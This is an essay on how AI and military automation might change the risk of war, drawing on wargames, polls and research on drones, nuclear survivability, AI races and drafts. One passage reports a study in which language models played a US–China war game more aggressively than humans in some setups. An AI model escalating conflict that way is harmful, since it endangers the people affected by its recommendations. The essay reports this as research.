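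Losing machines instead of people can also make it easier for leaders not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Calling off the strike would have been much harder for him if the aircraft had carried a crew. So uncrewed forces may cause more incidents while making each one less likely to grow into a war.

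Later tests give some support to this more reassuring view. Players in the CSIS games kept trying to slow the crisis down and contact the other side's leaders directly, and they thought human leaders, not algorithms, would decide how it went. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared language models with human players in a game about a war between the United States and China, is less reassuring about handing decisions to software. The models mostly chose similar actions to the humans, but they played more aggressively in some setups of the simulation. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

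Players in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refuses to, because this would still reduce the risk of accidents, according to Breaking Defense (2024). CNAS (2024) recommends standard signals for uncrewed vehicles, a way to signal that an owner has lost control of a vehicle, and a promise not to put nuclear weapons on them.

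### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons limit what a better conventional army can achieve. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win. Fearon thinks this is why nobody can safely invade North Korea, and swarms of excellent drones would not change that. In terms of Powell's condition, a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of anything worth fighting over.

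This protection lasts only as long as some of a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack. Submarines survive by hiding under the sea, and mobile launchers by moving around on land. If AI could find them all by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors, this protection would disappear.

Finding and destroying all of a state's weapons is extremely difficult. Suppose the state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. To be 90 percent sure, it would need a 99.5 percent chance against each launcher. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently, but one software error could make the attacker miss several launchers at once. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real targets.

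Fearon adds that the defender can respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and keeping bombers in the air. He notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Better missile defenses wouldn't remove the threat either, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons by other means, including smuggling. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that some of the necessary data analysis may be impossible even for very powerful computers.

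There is some evidence on the other side. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several air bases with 117 small drones that trucks had carried deep into Russia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, and American officials estimated about 20. Some were nuclear-capable bombers. The attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, but it showed that cheap drones can destroy part of a nuclear force that sits in the open.

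Submarines are the most important case, because Russia and three NATO countries rely on them to keep nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on patrol, navies would have sensors that would take until about 2130 to develop at today's pace. AI already helps researchers detect the faint magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes. It may also help them discover superconductors that would make the sensors more practical, though nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

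Tenfold faster research is only an assumption, and physics limits the range of magnetic sensors. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. A navy would need a huge number of sensors, though automation could supply thousands of small boats to carry them.

States may react to military AI long before it works. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND study in which experts feared that better data analysis could convince governments that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. A government that believed this might build more weapons or prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack. The danger is greatest for states with small arsenals, such as North Korea, which have fewer weapons and less money to hide them.

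### How automation could prevent wars

Automated defenses could also make wars less likely. Drones and mines that can stop an invasion give a small state deterrence by denial, meaning a larger neighbor doesn't attack because it expects to fail. Unlike nuclear deterrence, this doesn't require the small state to threaten mass killing.

Fearon's model shows why strong defenses help. Suppose two equally strong sides, A and B, are dividing a prize, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of it by fighting. Each side's chance of winning depends on who attacks.

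| Attacker's chance of winning | Shares for A that both states prefer to attacking |
|---|---|
| 35 percent | 25 to 75 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 to 60 percent |
| 60 percent | only 50 percent |
| 65 percent | none |

When defending is easier, rival states have more possible settlements to choose from, so bluffing and misjudgment are less likely to prevent one. Cheap machines should have this effect if they mainly make it harder to take ground, but they will have the opposite effect if they mainly let a state destroy its rival's drones, factories and control centers in a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that striking first is ever valuable enough to cause a war by itself. Even in 1914, European leaders, who greatly exaggerated its value, didn't see it as reason enough for war.

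Automation may also reduce the fear of demographic decline. A government that expects to have fewer soldiers every year has a reason to fight while it still has them, and machines that replace the missing recruits would weaken that reason. This matters little in the gas field example, because a loss of one point a year leaves plenty of time for concessions. It could matter more in a dispute over something that can't be conceded gradually. China, whose working-age population is shrinking, claims all of Taiwan. If Chinese leaders trust robots to make up for the missing soldiers, they have less reason to hurry, although Taiwan would then face the threat for longer.

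Small states are safer only after they have finished building their defenses. If a neighbor can see that a small state will be impossible to invade in two years, it has a reason to invade now. The small state could reduce this risk by buying mines and short-range drones first and long-range weapons later, since the neighbor would lose less if the small state could defend itself but not attack.

### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

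Some forecasters think the first state to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could dominate all the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to building it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare the idea with the nuclear balance of terror.

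*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument for deterrence into three claims. The first is that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. The second is that China would therefore attack or sabotage American projects, and the third is that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. The argument fails if any of these claims is wrong.

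Pruet and colleagues explain that the incentive to attack depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves gradually, the country that is behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting, and it has time to respond to each advance. If AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, attacking first becomes much more attractive. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes the second possibility seriously. It applies Fearon's theory and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

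Fearon himself disagrees, arguing that a state with nuclear weapons but no advanced AI would still be dangerous to invade and could resist threats to its vital interests. If so, China would not expect to lose everything, and the first claim fails. The United States already has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a far larger economy, but it hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon thinks terrorists with AI-designed biological weapons are a more serious danger than a great-power war.

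His argument is stronger against forecasts that the leader will conquer other nuclear powers than against the possibility that governments will believe such forecasts and act on them. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would make such an attack more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds that the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI.

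Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects: protecting data centers so that an attack would fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals, for example by sharing technology. Threatening retaliation is the least dependable of these against sabotage, because a government may not know who was responsible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines mutual restraint and reassurance with resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put resilience first rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

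Most states have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's reassurance doesn't apply to them directly. A large lead in AI could be decisive against a country like State A even if it could never be decisive against China or Russia. Such countries can rely on a nuclear-armed ally or try to build nuclear weapons themselves. South Korea, which already plans to replace conscripts with machines, relies on the United States, but in recent polls about 70 percent of South Koreans have said they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

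## Would war cost leaders less at home?

Leaders choose war, but other people do most of the dying and paying. The bargaining models in the last section leave this out because they treat a state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. One restraint on leaders is the political cost of war, which is what they lose at home by fighting: support, office, money, or the cooperation of the people who have to serve. If AI lets governments use machines to fight, that cost may fall.

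Critics of drones argue that if machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die and no draft is needed, so fewer people oppose a war and leaders go to war more readily. Walsh, a political scientist who has tested this idea, quotes the writer Peter Singer's worry about politicians who "can avoid the political consequences of the condolence letter". Security experts told Pruet and colleagues that AI could make war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

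Fewer deaths might change public opinion without changing what leaders do. Lower casualties might also matter more for some decisions than others, because a leader who needs public approval to start a war may not need it to continue or escalate one.

### How much do deaths reduce support?

The political scientist John Mueller studied American polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). He found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold:

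support = starting level − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

Early losses reduce support the most on this curve. Going from 100 casualties to 1,000 lowers support as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Halving casualties therefore preserves only about 4.5 points of support, and cutting them by 90 percent preserves 15. If Mueller is right, machines that replace a few infantry units will hardly affect public opinion, while machines that replace nearly all of them could keep a war popular for much longer. But his evidence comes from two long wars that the United States did not win, and casualties and weariness rose together in both.

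Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that Americans will accept deaths in a war they think is right and expect to win, and that expecting to win matters more. They found that American deaths in Iraq lowered President George W. Bush's approval in the year after Baghdad fell, but had little effect during the invasion or after Iraqis formally regained sovereignty in June 2004.

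People who already support a war tend to say that it is going well, so it is hard to tell whether confidence leads to support or support leads to confidence. But if Gelpi and his colleagues are right, robots would do little to help a leader whose voters think the war is failing.

### Does a draft restrain leaders?

In survey experiments, Americans supported war less under a draft than under a volunteer army (Horowitz and Levendusky 2011, *Drafting Support for War*). This held in several different settings, and the main reason was self-interest.

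In 1969 the US government ran something close to an experiment when it drew birth dates at random to decide which young men to draft first. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) uses surveys of the high school class of 1965 from before and after the lottery. Men with low numbers, who were likely to be called up, became more antiwar, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. The effect appeared only among men who had planned to go to college, in a sample of about 260. The two groups' opinions of the Vietnam War still differed in 1997, according to The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal*, though later researchers have questioned whether the draft had lasting effects on people's politics.

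Politicians also respond to risks to their own families. During the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam, members of Congress with sons of draft age were 10 to 17 percent less likely to vote for conscription than members with daughters of the same age. Their support recovered once their sons were too old to be drafted.

The effect of a draft on support for war also depends on how equally people think it shares the burden. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea. Telling them there would be a draft reduced support among Democrats, but by less if they were also told it would make sacrifice more equal. Neither piece of information changed support among Republicans. However, Peace Science Digest, which summarizes research for a general audience, describes a result from the same work in which a draft reduced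 support in both parties.

Countries with a draft don't start fewer conflicts, though all this suggests they should. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies 2024) examined 177 states from 1816 to 2011, counting the disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. Conscription was not associated with starting fewer of them, even among democracies. For the United States as it was in 2011, the paper's model estimates a 22 percent chance of starting a dispute that involves force in a given year, and 24.5 percent with a draft. Each estimate is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, so the difference means little.

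One explanation is that most drafts reach few people. Denmark conscripts only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group. During the Vietnam War, more than 57 percent of eligible American men legally avoided service. Margulies found that conscript and volunteer armies behave differently only when more than about 4 percent of the population is in uniform, which is rare. States that expect to fight are also more likely to keep large conscript armies, which could hide a restraining effect.

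In Warren's model in *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, pure conscription leads to more wars in countries where leaders need only weak support to start one, while a volunteer army leads to more wars where they need strong support. A small draft puts a heavy burden on the people it takes, but it can make war cheaper for everyone else because the government pays draftees less than volunteers would demand. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of an army of machines, as they do with a volunteer army, so by this logic such an army would encourage war mainly in countries where leaders need strong support.

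### Does public support rise when drones do the fighting?

Early in 2015, for *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke asked more than 3,000 Americans to read one of 12 versions of an invented news story about a planned attack in Yemen. About 300 people read each version. The versions varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (fighting terrorists, restraining a hostile state, stopping mass killing or protecting a government from overthrow). Readers of the drone versions were told that no American would be at risk.

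Readers favored drones over ground troops for all four purposes, and over piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killing. But the differences were small. Using drones instead of ground troops raised support by about as much as the usual gap in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public but would not make an unpopular war popular. Their volunteers came from an online marketplace for small jobs, so the sample did not represent the whole country.

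Even that small effect may be an overestimate. Leaders tend to choose drones when ground troops would face great danger, so readers may assume that a story about drones describes a different situation from one about ground troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) repeated the design in three further experiments, and drones lost their advantage over ground troops once readers had equivalent information about the conflict.

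Voters also seem to care whether an attack will work. In a 2014 poll on strikes against the armed group Islamic State, more Americans wanted to use both piloted aircraft and unmanned weapons than wanted to use only weapons that put no American at risk. This fits Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's emphasis on winning.

Walsh and Schulzke point out that greater autonomy cannot make American drone pilots much safer, because they already sit far from the battlefield. AI would therefore add little to the political appeal of strikes like those in their stories. In Ukraine, drone crews work within reach of enemy drones, so autonomy could save many of their lives. The biggest change would come if robots replaced infantry in a long ground war. The attacks in the stories were much smaller, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would react to a war fought that way.

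### When voters can pass on the bill

In *Democratic Militarism*, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that voters themselves can be the problem. His argument centers on the voter with the middle income, whose support a majority needs. If the army relies on expensive equipment and the rich pay most of the taxes, this voter gets the benefits of a war while paying less than a full share of its cost.

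Suppose five voters must decide whether to fight a war that costs $10,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of them. The army fights with machines, and each voter pays 2 percent of a year's income in tax.

| Income | Tax for the war | Gain or loss from the war |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $400 | +$600 |
| $30,000 | $600 | +$400 |
| $40,000 | $800 | +$200 |
| $60,000 | $1,200 | −$200 |
| $350,000 | $7,000 | −$6,000 |

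The war costs twice what it is worth, but three of the five voters gain from it and vote in favor. All five would vote against it if they had to serve instead, at a cost to each equivalent to $2,000, or if they had equal incomes and each paid $2,000 in tax. Caverley's theory therefore predicts that democracies become more aggressive when their armies rely on capital and their incomes are unequal. AI could increase both capital reliance and inequality, since it replaces soldiers with equipment and may concentrate wealth.

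Polls support part of this. In 2011, after ten years of war in Afghanistan and eight in Iraq, half of Americans said the two wars had made very little difference to their lives. In a 1967 poll, only 44 percent felt that the Vietnam War had affected them personally, and more of those people mentioned inflation than casualties. But when asked in the same poll what troubled them about the war, 31 percent mentioned casualties or killing and only 7 percent its rising cost. People can be upset by deaths outside their own families, which a theory based on self-interest leaves out.

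Caverley reports in *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism* that people's relative wealth predicts their support for military spending across several democracies, and that relative income is linked to Israelis' willingness to use force. He also notes that democracies took part in 43 percent of new conflicts between 2000 and 2009, up from under 15 percent between 1960 and 1989. That increase is weaker evidence, because there were many more democracies by 2000.

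A critic in a roundtable by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argues that dictators can also shift the burden of war, by taxing the poor or forcing them to serve while wealthy supporters benefit. The critic therefore expects autocracies to remain more aggressive than democracies, even if Caverley is right about voters. In that case, machines would make a bigger difference in a democracy, where the people who now bear the burden of war can vote.

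### The Iran war was unpopular from the start

The war with Iran shows that few American deaths do not guarantee public support. It began on 28 February 2026 with 900 strikes in 12 hours, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. By the ceasefire of 8 April, 13 American service members had died. Six died when an Iranian drone hit a port in Kuwait, and six when a tanker aircraft crashed in Iraq.

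A Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on 1 March, before most Americans had heard of any deaths, found that 27 percent approved of the strikes on Iran and 43 percent disapproved. In a Pew Research Center survey from 16 to 22 March, 38 percent said attacking Iran was the right decision and 59 percent said it was the wrong one. More than 70 percent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began in 2003, although it was a ground war that put far more soldiers at risk.

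Money was one reason. In the first poll, 45 percent said they would be less likely to support the campaign if fuel prices rose. Iran's attacks on shipping nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which pushed American gasoline from about $3 a gallon before the war to more than $4 by the end of March. The Pentagon told Congress that the first six days of the war had cost more than $11 billion. Robots would not have prevented either cost, since Iran could retaliate against oil tankers whether or not the attacking aircraft had pilots.

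Support also depended on casualties. In the same poll, 42 percent of Republicans said they would be less likely to support the campaign if Iran killed or injured American troops, compared with 34 percent if fuel prices rose. In a later Reuters/Ipsos poll in March, only about 7 percent of Americans wanted a large ground war.

President Trump began the war without majority support or a vote in Congress, but the United States fought mostly from the air and did not invade. The prospect of heavy losses therefore seems to have limited how the country fought more than whether it fought. If robots could carry out an invasion, that limit would weaken, although leaders would still have to deal with fuel prices and an occupation.

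### Continuing a war

Low casualties may matter more once a war has begun. General George Marshall said after the Second World War that "a democracy cannot fight a Seven Years' War", but the United States later fought in Afghanistan for twenty years. *Democratic Militarism* argues that such wars last so long partly because few of the intervening country's soldiers die. The book also describes how much these countries spent to put fewer soldiers at risk. British soldiers called firing a Javelin, an expensive anti-tank missile, "throwing a Porsche". Western troops fired more than 2,000 of them in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the enemy had few tanks.

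Leaders who want to keep fighting can also change who dies. Early in the Vietnam War, local draft boards had wide discretion, and death rates were 32 percent higher in counties where elections were not close. After a draft lottery removed this discretion, deaths fell quickly and the difference disappeared. The United States was withdrawing troops at the same time, so the lottery was probably not the only reason, but the pattern suggests that governments consider which voters' sons die.

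Russia's leaders have limited the political damage at home without replacing soldiers with robots. Vision of Humanity puts Russia's dead and wounded in Ukraine at about 1.4 million. The dead number more than 30 times the roughly 15,000 soldiers the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. The Soviet dead were mostly conscripts, and their mothers organized against the war once the government allowed more open criticism in the late 1980s.

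Russia's army now relies mostly on paid volunteers. Besides a signing bonus, the state usually pays a dead soldier's family more than 10 million rubles (about $120,000), or around eight years of average wages. Many recruits come from poor regions, and tens of thousands came from prisons, so the families with the most influence in Moscow have lost few people. Russia also jails people for criticizing the war, so it is hard to tell whether money or fear does more to limit opposition.

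The best test of how a draft would affect President Putin's support at home came in autumn 2022, when he mobilized reservists. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that his approval fell from 83 to 77 percent in the month of the mobilization and recovered by early 2023. That drop looks small, though people in a dictatorship may hide their views from pollsters. Putin has not repeated the mobilization even though his army needs the men, which suggests that he fears a bigger reaction next time.

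Russia's signing bonuses for volunteers are rising while recruitment falls. At December's average bonus, November's recruits alone would cost about $610 million. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore ease the financial burden on a government like Russia's more than the political one, at least until it runs out of volunteers and has to choose between machines and another draft.

Fewer deaths could also make a war easier to end. Leaders often claim that stopping would mean soldiers had died for nothing, but a government that has lost only machines has less reason to make that claim.

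### Escalating after the loss of a machine

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses a set of wargames to test whether the crew explains the difference in response.

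He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which acted as American planners in a dispute between two invented countries. One of the countries, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

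| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended diplomacy, patrols or a show of force | 4 | 0 |
| Planned a military recovery mission | 1, only if easy | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three with the crewed plane is 1 in 35. For so few games, that is fairly strong evidence that the type of aircraft mattered.

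The players' discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". They still worried that doing nothing would look weak, and most proposed firmer patrols or diplomatic protests. Players who had lost a crew talked about American lives, and two of the three teams wanted to recover the bodies from enemy territory despite the risk. But they chose limited targets to avoid a wider war.

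Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American military officers, who picked a response from a five-step scale from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived.

The mild reaction may also encourage attacks on drones. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, presumably because they expected less retaliation. He also argued in an earlier version of the paper that drones lead states to use force more often. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, which describes his later book, says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", so states can clash without going straight to war. The overall risk of war depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one leads to war. If drones triple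 the number of incidents, that chance must drop to less than a third of its previous level for the overall risk to fall.

The players also lost only one drone, which the United States could easily replace. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. A country that had replaced most of its soldiers with machines could not ignore the destruction of those machines, because it would have little else to defend itself with.

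### Soldiers can refuse

Even a ruler who ignores voters needs soldiers who will obey. In 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused to attack. General Philippe Pétain had some of them shot, but he also improved food and leave and put off large offensives. In Russia that year, the capital's garrison joined the protesters it had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. German sailors refused to sail for a last battle in October 1918, and their revolt spread until the kaiser lost power and Germany signed an armistice. Portuguese officers, tired of 13 years of colonial war in Africa, overthrew their government in 1974, and Portugal soon gave up the colonies.

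Soldiers can also refuse to keep fighting by leaving. Roughly 200,000 Ukrainians have deserted or left their units without permission, and Ukraine's government has had to plan its recruitment and offensives around the resulting shortage of soldiers. Autonomous weapons can't desert, so a government that relied on them would lose this source of information about how much fighting its people will accept.

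The public also takes cues from soldiers. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?* found that in France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, support for an operation depends significantly on whether people think the soldiers themselves favor it, partly because people expect willing soldiers to fight better. Voters could not use that cue to judge a war fought by robots.

But soldiers do not always push for peace. In 1931, Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway and used it as an excuse to seize Manchuria against their own government's wishes. In June 2023, the Wagner Group, a Russian private army, marched toward Moscow because its leader thought the defense ministry was running the war badly. Machines that obey orders would make actions like these less likely.

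The people who build and operate the machines could still refuse to take part. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. Ukraine's separate drone branch has about 2 percent of the country's military personnel, so a ruler who depended on a similar force would need to keep far fewer people loyal and could pay them well.

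### Did mass armies win people the vote?

If soldiers can refuse to fight, governments that need millions of them have a reason to offer something in return. Before the First World War, about 40 percent of men in Britain could not vote. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men of 19 who had served in the war, and to many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Historians often link the political power of poorer citizens in ancient Athens to their importance in war as rowers of the city's warships.

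Taxes followed a similar pattern. The top rate of American income tax was 7 percent in 1915 and 77 percent in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilized mass armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich far more than countries that did not. They argue that when the state conscripted poor men, fairness seemed to require it to tax the rich more heavily.

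The timing does not prove that mass armies caused either change. Governments also needed revenue to pay for the war, and in 1918 they feared revolutions like Russia's. Infantry had displaced armored horsemen on European battlefields by about 1500, but most ordinary men could not vote for more than three centuries afterward. Prussia had universal conscription from 1813, yet from 1849 to 1918 its voting system gave richer men's votes far more weight. Russia closed the loopholes in its draft in 1874, but the tsar allowed no national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass army.

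Mass armies probably gave ordinary people more bargaining power, which they used successfully in some countries and not in others. If robots replaced soldiers, people would still have other leverage because governments need their taxes and work, unless machines also took over most civilian jobs.

Rights also seem to outlast the armies that may have helped create them. When the United States ended the draft in 1973, nobody lost the vote, though the top rate of income tax fell from 70 percent to 28 percent over the next 15 years. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, gave women the vote the next year, and has been a democracy ever since.
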